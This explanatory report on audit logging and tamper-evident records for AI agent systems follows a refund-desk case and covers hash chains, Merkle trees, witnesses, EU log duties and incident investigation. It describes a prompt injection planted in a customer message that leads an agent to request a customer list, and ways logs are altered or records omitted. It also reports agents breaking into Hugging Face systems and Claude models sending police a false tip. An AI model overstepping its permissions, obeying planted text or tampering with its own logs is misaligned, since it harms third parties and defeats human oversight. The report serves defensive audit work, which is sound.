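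The log should record each stage of an approval. If B had asked to send the money to a bank account, the desk would need separate records of the held request, the manager's decision, and the call when the gateway checked it again. The decision record should identify the manager, the exact payment shown on the approval screen, and the time, since a manager who approves 30 requests in a minute probably didn't read them. Symphony's specification includes a separate event for requests that software approved automatically. An audit log needs the same distinction, or an investigator may attribute an automatic approval to a person.

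### Symphony and OpenTelemetry compared

The specification from Kotliarskyi and colleagues requires every log entry about a ticket to include the ticket's internal ID and readable name, and every entry about an agent's session to include a session ID. The supervisor should also log the outcome of each action and a concise reason for any failure, but avoid logging large raw payloads. If a log destination fails, the supervisor keeps running where possible and issues a warning elsewhere.

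These rules would let an engineer find out that a run had failed and roughly why. But they don't require an entry for each tool call, so a refund desk could follow them fully and still have no record of a refund.

OpenTelemetry, the tracing toolkit, comes closer. It represents each step as a span, a timed record that can identify the larger step it belongs to. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists standard field names for an agent's identifier and readable name. The monitoring company Honeycomb also requires an identifier for the conversation, which lets its software group the steps of one run.

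| Field | Symphony's required log fields | OpenTelemetry's agent conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ticket ID and name | The desk must add it |
| Attempt | None | Conversation identifier, if the desk creates a new one for each attempt |
| Agent | Session ID only | Agent identifier and name |
| Principal, credential and fencing number | None | The desk must add them |
| Action and arguments | None for individual tool calls | Tool name; arguments if the desk turns them on |
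| Policy version and decision | None | The desk must add them |
| Result | Outcome and reason for failure | Errors; full output if the desk turns it on |
| Preceding event | None | The larger step that contains this one |

According to the course lesson *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, software that follows the conventions should not capture the model's inputs or outputs by default. This protects customers' data, but a company that keeps this default may find during an investigation that it has the timing of every step and little of the content.

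The conventions were also still in development in May 2026. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in five successive versions, including one that replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A search for the new name would miss every record written under the old one. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, advises companies to adopt the conventions while keeping track of versions. The refund desk can use the conventions for timing and tool names, add its own fields for authority and policy, and store the format version in each record. It should also turn off sampling for its audit log, for the reason given earlier.

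### Measuring the record

Nian and colleagues propose measures for judging whether a log can support an audit. Each is a share between 0 and 100%:

- **Action coverage** is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all.
- **Record fidelity** is the share of necessary fields that the record preserves, averaged over the actions it covers.
- **Lifecycle coverage** is the share of a run's phases, such as a retry or a wait for approval, that someone can identify from the record.
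- **Policy decidability** is the share of rules for which the record is sufficient to determine whether the agent complied.
- **Attribution completeness** is the share of relevant actions with a full chain from the component that acted back to the principal.

The first two are easy to calculate for T-417. Suppose the desk compares its six records with the email provider's log and the board's history. It finds that B also sent the customer a confirmation and marked the task as done, and that neither action is in the audit log. Counting the claims, there were eight relevant actions:

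action coverage = 6 ÷ 8 = 75%

Suppose also that the desk considers five fields necessary to reconstruct an action: agent, action, arguments, result and time. Five of the records have all five. Record 3 has only four, because the gateway did not store what the read returned:

record fidelity = (5 × 5/5 + 4/5) ÷ 6 = 96.7%

Neither figure can replace the other. If the gateway had recorded all eight actions but stored only the tool's name and the time, coverage would be 100% and fidelity 40%. Calculating coverage also requires a count of the actions that took place, which the log alone cannot provide. If the desk had not checked the email provider and the board, it would have calculated coverage as 6 out of 6.

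Lifecycle coverage has a similar weakness. A missing approval phase may mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish between the two. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. In T-417, the board could add a record when A's lease lapses to mark the end of A's attempt. The measure also counts short and long phases equally, so a log with 90% of its phases might lack one step or a thousand. To account for this, they pair the measure with a count of the missing steps or time.

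Under attribution completeness, a chain with any missing link scores zero. Suppose B exports the customer list under T-418, the task that A created after reading the customer's message. If the record names B and the head of customer support but omits A, the export scores zero, even though two of the three names are correct. The team's own gateway has this problem. It records each call's arguments, output, time and policy decision, but it identifies only the calling agent and its session, not the full line of authority.

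The framework is most useful as a checklist. It gives no guidance on what percentage is good enough, and its authors have not yet used it for a complete audit of a working system. They propose a one-page disclosure that covers what a product records, which rules can be checked against the record, and what happens when logs are missing. A company buying an agent could reasonably ask for one.

### How one missing field can make rules undecidable

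A log with 96.7% fidelity may still lack the one field needed to check a rule. Nian and colleagues give a short proof of this for rules that software can check, such as "this tool needs prior approval". Checking a rule against the log can show that the agent complied, show that it violated the rule, or be inconclusive. If a required field is missing from every record that could bear on the rule, the log can't supply the full set of fields the rule requires, so the check is always inconclusive.

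The refund desk might have a rule that an agent may receive data only about the customer whose task it holds. To check whether agents followed it, an investigator has to know whose data each read returned. Record 3 shows that B asked for the payments on order 88213, but a faulty tool could have returned every order in the system. If the gateway never stores the results of reads, the investigator has this problem with every task. If half of the desk's daily actions are reads, six months of logs would contain about 1.8 million read records, and the investigator couldn't use any of them to confirm that the rule was followed.

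Because the field was missing, the desk also could not check whether an agent had sent an email after receiving another customer's address, or whether it had opened more than ten accounts in a day. Adding the customer's number to the record of each read would let the desk check all three rules.

The proof defines a rule as decidable only when every required field is present, which is slightly too strict in practice. If a rule requires a refund to be under $100 and have a manager's approval, a $150 refund violates it even if the log has no field for approvals. Without that field, an investigator couldn't clear a $60 refund but could still find some violations.

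The log needs to include every relevant event, as well as all the fields for each one. For example, checking a rule that allows one refund per duplicated charge requires a record of every refund. If the log omits a second refund, the agent will appear to have complied. The framework excludes rules that can't be reduced to fields, such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", because someone has to judge what the disclosed text reveals.

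### Full content, digests and secrets

The desk could store the full text of everything an agent reads and writes, or only a digest, meaning a hash of the text. Anyone with a copy of T-417's text could use the digest to check that the agent had received exactly that text. But nobody can rebuild the text from the digest, so if no copy survives, the investigator can't find the line about the customer list.

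Digests also hide short values poorly. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can compute the digest of every one in seconds. For such values, the desk should use a keyed digest, which requires a secret key to compute, and keep the key from the people who read the log.

A good compromise is to store order numbers, amounts and decisions in the log itself, and put the free text in a separate store that fewer people can open. For that text, the log then needs only a reference and a digest. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* recommends a similar arrangement for systems in production. The desk might delete the text of most tasks after 30 days but keep it longer when a task involved a refusal, an old fencing number or an unknown outcome. T-417 would meet two of these conditions. However, a planted instruction might succeed within the agent's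 permissions without meeting any of them, and its text would then be deleted after 30 days.

Secrets can enter a log even if the gateway records a token's identifier instead of the token. A customer may paste a full card number into a complaint, and an error message may contain a password. Software can search for known patterns, but it will miss a secret in an unfamiliar format. Listing the fields that the gateway may store and leaving out everything else is safer. The gateway has to leave out the other fields before it writes the record, because backups and search tools soon copy it. It should also leave a note such as "card number removed", so that a reader doesn't mistake a deletion for an empty field.

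Personal data is harder to avoid, because every refund record is about a customer. The desk can use customer numbers in place of names and addresses, restrict who may read the log, and record each time someone reads it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with laws that require companies to minimise personal data, but do not establish which methods would satisfy both needs.

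### How much data this produces

A record with the fields above might take 2 KB, so the desk's 20,000 daily records would take 40 MB, or about 7.3 GB over six months. A second set of records from the services would roughly double that. If each of the 500 daily tasks also produced a 400 KB transcript, the transcripts would add 200 MB a day, or about 37 GB over six months, and all of this would fit on an ordinary laptop.

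Reading the log is much harder than storing it. Six months of the gateway's log would contain about 3.65 million records. At ten seconds each, one person would need more than five years of full-time work to read them. Fixed names and codes would therefore help the desk more than leaving out small fields to save space, because a search for "refused exports" would find all of them. Privacy is a better reason than storage to limit the free text, because the more complaint text the log holds, the more a thief could copy.

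### Legal duties in the European Union

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

Among high-risk systems, the article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems. Their logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company handbook, presents a similar list as the minimum for high-risk systems in general, which is more than the law requires. None of those fields would show which agent held a task or which policy allowed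 an action, so a company could comply with Article 12 and still be unable to explain T-417.

Article 19 sets the retention period for providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, and Article 26(6) sets it for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both groups must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law, most likely data protection law, provides otherwise.

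The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

| High-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

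A system already in use before the Act's requirements start to apply to it is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, shows that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The duties for products may also become narrower. The European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law gives equivalent protection, which would allow some of the Act's requirements to be limited.

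An ordinary refund desk is probably not a high-risk system. The company would need to reassess that if it used the same agents to screen job applicants or assess customers' credit. Where the duties apply, six months is the minimum for keeping logs, and it can be too short for an investigation. About a year passed between the first report of the Copilot fault and its repair. A company that kept logs for only six months could not have gone back to the start of that year to check which other records of file access had survived.

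## Protecting the log from loss and alteration

A log that has to last for six months can lose records or acquire false ones in that time. The refund desk has to plan for at least four causes:

- The gateway crashes while its latest records are still in memory.
- An administrator edits the log to hide a mistake or a theft.
- An intruder takes over a machine and removes the traces.
- An agent with write access to its own log deletes it, perhaps to free disk space or because planted text told it to.

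Few agent systems guard against any of this. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed had a way to reveal tampering. According to Surapani and colleagues, the NCCoE has identified audit trail integrity as a gap and called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns log protection to the organisation that runs the agents, so the desk can't leave it to a vendor.

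### A store that agents cannot edit

The first remedy is to keep the log in a separate account with its own administrators. The gateway and the services get permission to add records, but not to change or delete them. Most agents need no access, and an agent that has to write to the log should get the same add-only permission. Agent 7 then can't remove the entry for 10:14, whatever instructions a customer's message contains.

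The log account's own administrators could still delete records. Write-once storage prevents this by refusing changes until a set date. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that cryptography can only reveal that a log has been deleted, not prevent the deletion. They give a writable CD and a paper printout as examples of storage that can prevent deletion, and mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

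The gateway already logs each request before sending it, but a crash can still lose the record if the log store hasn't saved it. For refunds, the gateway should also wait until the store confirms that it has saved the record before sending the request. If the store is down, refunds have to wait. The gateway can let agents continue with harmless reads and keep the records of those reads in a local file, but until it forwards them, they could be lost or altered if the gateway fails or is compromised.

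Add-only permission also lets an intruder add false records, or enough junk to make the real ones hard to find. The store should therefore attach its own arrival time and the sender's account to every record, and limit how many records each sender can add.

### Hash chains

A hash chain makes changes to stored records detectable. The hash of each record also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)

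Here e_i is record number i, h_i is its hash, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a 32-byte value. SHA-256 is designed to make it impractical to find two different inputs with the same value. The first record uses a fixed starting value, h_0.

The table shows a chain of three records from T-417. The hashes are invented, with four characters in place of the usual 64.

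| i | Record | Hash when written | Hash after someone changes record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:10:20, B claims T-417 | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| 2 | 09:12:00, B refunds $60: paid | a93f | 27d0 |
| 3 | 09:13:00, A tries to refund $60: refused | e804 | 6b5a |

Suppose an administrator has stolen $540 and changes the refund in record 2 to $600 to explain the missing money. Anyone who recomputes the hash of record 2 now gets 27d0, which doesn't match the stored a93f. If the administrator replaces a93f with 27d0, record 3 fails the check instead, because its hash depends on record 2's. Correcting record 3's hash then makes record 4 fail, and so on through the log.

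But the administrator can also recompute all the later hashes, and the chain will then pass every check. Anyone who can write to the whole chain can do this, because the formula contains no secret. At 48 microseconds per record, the speed of a prototype described below, rebuilding a day's 20,000 records would take about a second, and six months' records about three minutes.

### Signatures, outside copies and destroyed keys

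The gateway can sign each hash with a private key, so that an administrator who can edit the file but can't read the key can't sign a rebuilt chain. Nian and colleagues rank signed records highest on a four-level scale, above hash-chained, append-only and unprotected ones. That ranking depends on how well the key is protected, since an intruder who controls the gateway can usually sign anything.

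The desk can also send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. If the auditor received e804 at 09:15, a rebuilt chain that ends in 6b5a will not match. The hash is 32 bytes and contains no readable customer data, but it protects only the records written before the desk sent it. At about 14 records a minute, sending the hash hourly leaves up to about 830 records that someone could still rewrite, while sending it every minute leaves about 14.

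Schneier and Kelsey designed a third method in the late 1990s for machines that are often offline. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each record, the logging machine:

1. uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the latest hash
2. hashes the key to produce the next one
3. destroys the old key

An intruder who arrives at 09:14 finds only the key for the next record. Because the hash function can't practically be reversed, the intruder can't recover the key from 09:12 or produce a valid code for an altered refund. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can compute every later key and check the whole log.

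The method fails if a copy of an old key survives, for example in a backup of the machine's memory. It also doesn't stop the intruder from deleting old records or writing false new ones. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that a machine with a constant, reliable connection can simply send each record away as it writes it. The refund desk has such a connection, so it should do this. Destroying keys is more useful for an agent on a delivery driver's tablet, which may be offline for hours.

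### Merkle trees

A hash chain makes it awkward to check a single record. Suppose a customer's bank wants proof that the $60 refund was in that day's log. With the chain above, the desk would have to hand over every later record, including other customers' records. Even if the chain covered only a hash of each record, the bank would need about 10,000 hashes on average.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing pairs of the results, until a single top hash covers everything. Take records 3 to 6 from the earlier table for T-417, and call their hashes a, b, c and d:

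- left = H(a, b)
- right = H(c, d)
- top = H(left, right)

The refund is record 5, so its hash is c. The desk uses an inclusion proof to show the bank that the log includes the refund. It gives the bank the record and two hashes, d and left. The bank hashes the record to get c, combines c with d to get right, and combines left with right to get the top hash. If this matches the top hash that the desk published earlier, the refund was in the log.

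Each time the log doubles in size, an inclusion proof grows by only one hash. For 20,000 records, a proof needs at most 15 hashes, because 20,000 is between 2^14 (16,384) and 2^15 (32,768). At 32 bytes per hash, that is 480 bytes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) built a log of this kind with 80 million events. A proof for one event took about 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain.

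A consistency proof shows that a later log still begins with the same records as an earlier one. Suppose the auditor has the top hash for the four records above, and the desk then adds four more. The new top hash combines the old top hash with one hash that covers the four new records. The desk sends the auditor that one hash, and the auditor checks that combining it with the old top hash produces the new one. If someone had altered the refund, the check would fail. Most consistency proofs need more hashes than this, but a proof for a log of 20,000 records never needs more than 16.

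Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses both kinds of proof on a large scale. The logs let site owners discover certificates issued without their permission. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) puts one byte in front of each record and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record. A company building its own tree could easily miss this step.

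These measures help only if somebody checks the log. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log operator who knows nobody will ever check a particular top hash can alter the records behind it without detection. The desk therefore needs an auditor who regularly asks for consistency proofs and looks up some individual records.

### Outside witnesses

A dishonest operator can also keep two logs. The desk could show its auditor a log with a $60 refund and the bank another with a $600 refund, and each log would pass its checks. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that Certificate Transparency's checks have this weakness.

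A witness is an outside party that keeps the latest top hash it has signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. It doesn't examine the records themselves. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a log has only grown, but several are needed to establish that everyone has received the same version.

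Such a log is now fairly easy to build. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda added one to a public directory of encryption keys in fewer than 500 lines of code. The directory uses three witnesses from a free public network and requires signatures from two of them, which adds less than a second to each update.

A refund log has to stay private, and *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes a form of witnessed log that allows this. The company keeps the log and sends witnesses only checkpoints, which are short signed messages containing the number of records and a hash that covers them all. It also declares the longest interval it will leave between checkpoints, so a missing one is a warning. Under the proposal, a second server run by the company doesn't count as a witness, and records added since the last witnessed checkpoint have no more protection than those in an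 unwitnessed log. The proposal is an individual internet draft, so its details may change, but the desk could start by sending its auditor a checkpoint every hour.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines most of these methods for agents. Its prototype turns each tool call into a structured record and adds it to a hash chain. It groups every 100 records into a Merkle tree, links the top hash to the previous group's, and posts the result on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. The records themselves stay with the company.

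Plain logging used a median of 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per record, while the full system used 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. For the refund desk, the difference would add about half a second of computing and 5 MB of storage a day. The slowest 1% of records took about 30 milliseconds, because the prototype prepares a blockchain transaction after every hundredth record. Most of the test data was synthetic, but five real runs of a coding agent showed a similar pattern.

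The team then tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions and measured how often each version of the system detected it:

| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last record because no later hash depended on it. The chain's high figures also imply that the simulated attacker did not change the later hashes. The chain would have missed an attacker who rebuilt them, as the administrator did above, and only a hash stored elsewhere would have exposed the change.

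Posting the hashes for 100,000 records would cost a projected $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. For the refund desk, that is about $1,377 or 46 cents a day. The desk would take about seven minutes to fill each group of 100 records, and the records in a group would have no outside protection until it was full.

The experiment doesn't show that the blockchain is worth having, because the team did not test a simpler outside witness. The blockchain was the only tested component that exposed a second version of the log, but a witness that compares each new hash with the last one performs the same check. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or a witnessed log may be cheaper and simpler where two organisations have agreed on an auditor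 in advance.

A blockchain helps mainly in disputes between parties who never agreed on a witness. Even then, someone has to preserve the records, and the other party has to know which blockchain account belongs to the company. A refund desk has little reason to use a blockchain because it can choose its witness in advance. A company has more reason to use one if its agents deal with strangers' agents.

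### Missing records

All these methods protect only records that reached the log. An action that nobody recorded leaves every hash and signature valid. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on a log that the software around an agent kept about itself. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log flagged none of them, while a separate log outside that software flagged all 28.

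The paper therefore argues that signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of a company's own records can't prove that its agents complied with a rule.

Sequence numbers reveal some omissions, but not calls that bypass the gateway. If the gateway numbers each call when it arrives and the log goes from 5 to 7, call 6 is missing. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), a draft format for records of agents' actions, requires the numbers to start at zero and rejects both gaps and duplicates. A duplicate may be a harmless repeat, sent when a program submits the same record twice, or it may mean that someone has signed two different histories.

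Deleting the newest records leaves no gap either. If someone removes the last record for T-417, the log ends with B's refund at 09:12 and looks complete. Toraman notes that only an authenticated checkpoint can expose this. He adds that a mismatch with the checkpoint doesn't show whether the cause was a deletion, a second version of the log or an error.

Schneier and Kelsey's logs start and end with special records, so a log with no closing record is either still in use or has been cut short. The refund desk runs continuously, but it can close its log file at midnight and start the next one with the final hash from the old file.

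During the day, the gateway can send the witness a heartbeat every minute with the latest record number, even when no agent is working. If the heartbeats stop at 09:12, someone should find out whether the gateway crashed, the network failed or an intruder cut the log off. If the last heartbeat reported record 6 and the log ends at record 5, record 6 is missing.

### Comparing the log with the services' own counts

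The desk has to compare its log with the services' records every day to find actions that bypassed the gateway. Suppose the payment service's records show 412 refunds worth $19,860, while the gateway's log shows 411 worth $19,800. A $60 refund is missing from the log, and the desk can get its time and the token used from the payment service.

The desk should compare individual call numbers as well as the totals, because one missing refund and one invented refund of the same amount would cancel out in the totals. A refund that starts just before midnight may fall on different days in the two records, so the desk should check any mismatch again the next day before it raises an alarm.

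A full comparison is not always practical. For example, the old shipping system may have no export function, so someone has to look up each address change by hand. In that case, the desk can pick 300 actions at random from the service's records and look for each one in the log.

If a share p of all actions is missing from the log, the chance that the log contains all 300 sampled actions is (1 − p)^300. For p = 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So if the desk finds all 300, it can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of actions are missing. If one of the 300 is missing, this limit rises to about 1.6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the desk would need to sample about 3,000 actions and find all of them in the log.

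The sample has to come from the service's records, because a sample drawn from the log can't reveal actions missing from it. The test is better at finding a general fault than a single concealed action. A limit of 1% still allows for up to 200 missing actions a day, and if an intruder has removed the record of one action from a day's 20,000, a sample of 300 has only a 1.5% chance of including that action. The desk should therefore compare every refund and export with the log.

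Some actions may be missing from both records. *Capture-recapture*, a method that biologists use to count wild animals, can estimate how many. In the earlier example of two logs that each miss 1% of the day's actions, each log would contain 19,800 actions, and about 19,602 of these would appear in both. From these counts, the estimated total is:

19,800 × 19,800 ÷ 19,602 = 20,000

Together the logs contain 19,998 different actions, so about two are in neither. This simple version assumes that the logs lose records independently.

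*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tested the approach on a system that loses records by itself. When the sources included a record of what had actually changed by the end, the estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. When the only sources were two logs from the monitoring software, it did so in 10. The desk should therefore base such an estimate on the payment service's ledger, because two copies of the gateway's traces could give a precise but wrong answer.

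### Erasing personal data

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, often requires a company to erase customers' personal data when they ask. It makes exceptions, such as for data the company needs to defend a legal claim, but these will not cover every complaint in the log. Deleting a record from the middle of a hash chain breaks the later links just as an attack would.

The desk avoids this for complaints by keeping their text outside the log. Under Mih's proposal, the company deletes the text but keeps the hash, and all the proofs still work. To stop anyone from guessing a short text from its hash, the desk can add a long random value to each text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text.

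Copies of the text may also survive in backups. If the desk encrypts each text, it can make every copy unreadable at once by deleting the encryption key. Agent Flight Recorder, however, derives a key for each group of records from a master secret, then derives each record's key from the group's key. Deleting one record's key doesn't make that record permanently unreadable, because anyone with the group's key can recompute the deleted key. A desk that expects erasure requests should instead create a separate random key for each customer.

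Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether deleting keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps the data, and whether the remaining information can still identify someone. After the desk erases the complaint in T-417, for example, the log still contains order 88213, and the order database may still link that number to the customer.

Erasure can also destroy evidence. The person who planted the line about the customer list could ask the desk to erase T-417 before anyone investigates. The desk should first check for an open investigation, and log who approved each erasure and which records it affected. For bulk deletion, Crosby and Wallach's tree can carry a mark such as "keep" from individual records up to the top hash. A company that deletes old records can then prove that none of them had the mark.

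### Records that were false from the start

A record that was wrong when it was written will pass every check in this section as long as nobody changes it. For example, a fault might make the gateway record a $60 refund when the payment service paid $600. The gateway would then hash and sign the wrong amount, and the witness would sign a checkpoint that covers it.

An intruder can produce the same result on purpose. Schneier and Kelsey note that an attacker who controls a machine can make it write anything to its log, and an agent's account of its own work in a transcript can be just as false. Under Mih's proposal, witnesses therefore confirm only that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. Showing that the record is accurate requires separate evidence, such as confirmation from the other party to the transaction. At the refund desk, that evidence is the payment service's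 own entry for $600, and the daily comparison would show a $540 difference.

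## Reconstructing what happened

At 09:30, someone at the refund desk reviews the morning's refusals and finds two for T-417. The gateway refused a request for the customer list at 09:11:20 and a $60 refund at 09:13. In between, it allowed another $60 refund on the same order. The reviewer has to find out which agents made these requests, whether the company paid once or twice, and why an agent handling a refund asked for the customer list.

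OpenAI faced similar questions on a far larger scale in July 2026, after agents it was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done. METR and Redwood Research both study the risks of advanced AI. The team concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

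### How long an action can go unnoticed

An investigation can use only the records that still exist when it starts, so a late discovery limits what anyone can establish.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases from the company's own tests and internal use in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites and servers. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and notified the government agencies involved. In one case, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that this happened on 18 July and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in their website's records, marked as spam.

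The police had a record of the tip all along but no reason to look for it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). After an 81-day delay at the refund desk, the main log would still be intact, but the desk would have deleted the text of most tasks because it keeps that text for only 30 days.

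In the Hugging Face case, the target of the attack noticed first. OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The agents' activity begins |
| 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
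| 20 | OpenAI recognises that its agents were probably involved in the intrusion |

The alert came eleven days after the activity started, but OpenAI then took only about a day to find the link with Hugging Face. An earlier warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged activity that staff traced to the same kind of test. They advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

To learn of problems, the refund desk should therefore search its own records for refusals and mismatches, and also give customers and service providers a contact for reporting actions that look wrong. A report is useful only if it includes something the desk can search for, such as an order number or a token identifier.

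### Preserving records and revoking credentials

If an agent is still causing harm, the desk should cut off its access at once, even if that loses some evidence. In T-417, the gateway has already refused the two worrying requests, so the desk can take a few minutes to save what would otherwise disappear:

1. Put T-417 on hold, so that no other agent claims it and reads the same text, and save the text with its history of edits.
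2. Pause the programs running agents A and B without restarting them, since a restart would erase their memory. Copy their transcripts and working folders.
3. List the tokens each agent holds, then cancel them and tell the authorisation server to issue no more.
4. Copy the relevant records from the board, the authorisation server, the gateway, the services and the host machines, and suspend automatic deletion.
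5. Compute a hash of each copy and note who made it and when.

OpenAI took similar steps on 5 July, when it found signs that someone or something had gained administrator access to its internal package repository. It took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. According to METR, the replacement server that OpenAI started the next day held none of the messages agents had left on the old one, so anyone replacing a faulty component should copy its storage first.

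Making the copy promptly also matters. OpenAI collected the main store of messages on 20 July, a week after the last events that METR studied. METR thought it unlikely that anyone had changed the entries in the meantime but couldn't rule it out.

### Stating the question

"What went wrong?" is too broad a question for an investigation because nobody can tell when it has been answered. Before starting, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven narrower questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had received and in what order the main events occurred. They limited the inquiry to 26 June through 13 July and excluded other subjects, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Readers who know these limits can see that the lack of findings on safeguards doesn't imply approval. A drawback is that OpenAI chose the dates, which exclude related activity before and after them.

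For T-417, the desk could ask:

- How many refunds did the company pay on order 88213?
- Which agents requested a refund, and did each hold the task at the time?
- Which agent requested the customer list, and did anyone receive it?
- What led the agent to request it?

Good records can settle the first three questions, which are about events. The fourth is about a cause, so its answer will usually be less certain.

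The desk also needs the exact wording of a rule at the time to judge whether an agent broke it. In the Philadelphia case, Bot Mutiny reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. An investigator who knew only that the model had "limits on what it could submit" might wrongly conclude that it had disobeyed them.

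### Collecting by task and credential

The desk should collect every record that carries a relevant identifier, whether or not the record looks suspicious. It can start with the board, which lists two attempts at T-417. It can then get the tokens issued for those attempts from the authorisation server, and every call made with those tokens from the gateway and services. The desk should also collect any tasks that the two agents created.

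The desk then needs to search in the other direction, by asking the payment service for every refund on order 88213, including refunds that name no task. This would find a refund that somebody made with a stolen key, which a search for T-417 would miss.

METR's experience shows how much a search for suspicious records can miss. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. To test the set, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the investigators could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

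For the investigators' third visit, OpenAI searched for every transcript from the relevant tests that mentioned the message board's location. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, which brought the team's total to about 1,300. The wider set changed the findings enough that the team substantially expanded and revised its report. Searching for a shared location also finds agents that behaved in ways investigators did not expect, which a search for known steps tends to miss.

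A separate Anthropic review, published in September 2026, had a similar problem. It covered incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents but had overlooked a group of tests that also had internet access. That group contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

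Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. Finding the known cases again is a useful test of a search. If the refund desk looks for other customers who sent the planted line, for example, its search should at least return T-417. But a search could pass that test and still miss a differently worded request.

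### Joining the sources

Each source covers only part of T-417, so the desk has to match records that describe the same event. The board and the authorisation server both record the task and fencing numbers. The authorisation server, the gateway and the payment service all record the token's identifier. The call number then identifies a single request, and the attempt number links the gateway's record to the right transcript.

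The joined records establish that both agents acted. A and B each claimed T-417 on the board, but a claim alone doesn't show that an agent did anything. The authorisation server issued token 7f3c21 to A and token 9a40d5 to B. The gateway then recorded B's refund under 9a40d5 at 09:12 and A's refused refund attempt under 7f3c21 at 09:13. The payment service has one refund on order 88213, also under 9a40d5, so two separately kept records support B's refund.

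The evidence for A's request is slightly weaker because the gateway refused the request, so the payment service has no entry for it. A's transcript supports the gateway's record, since it contains both the refund call and the refusal, but the transcript is partly the agent's own account.

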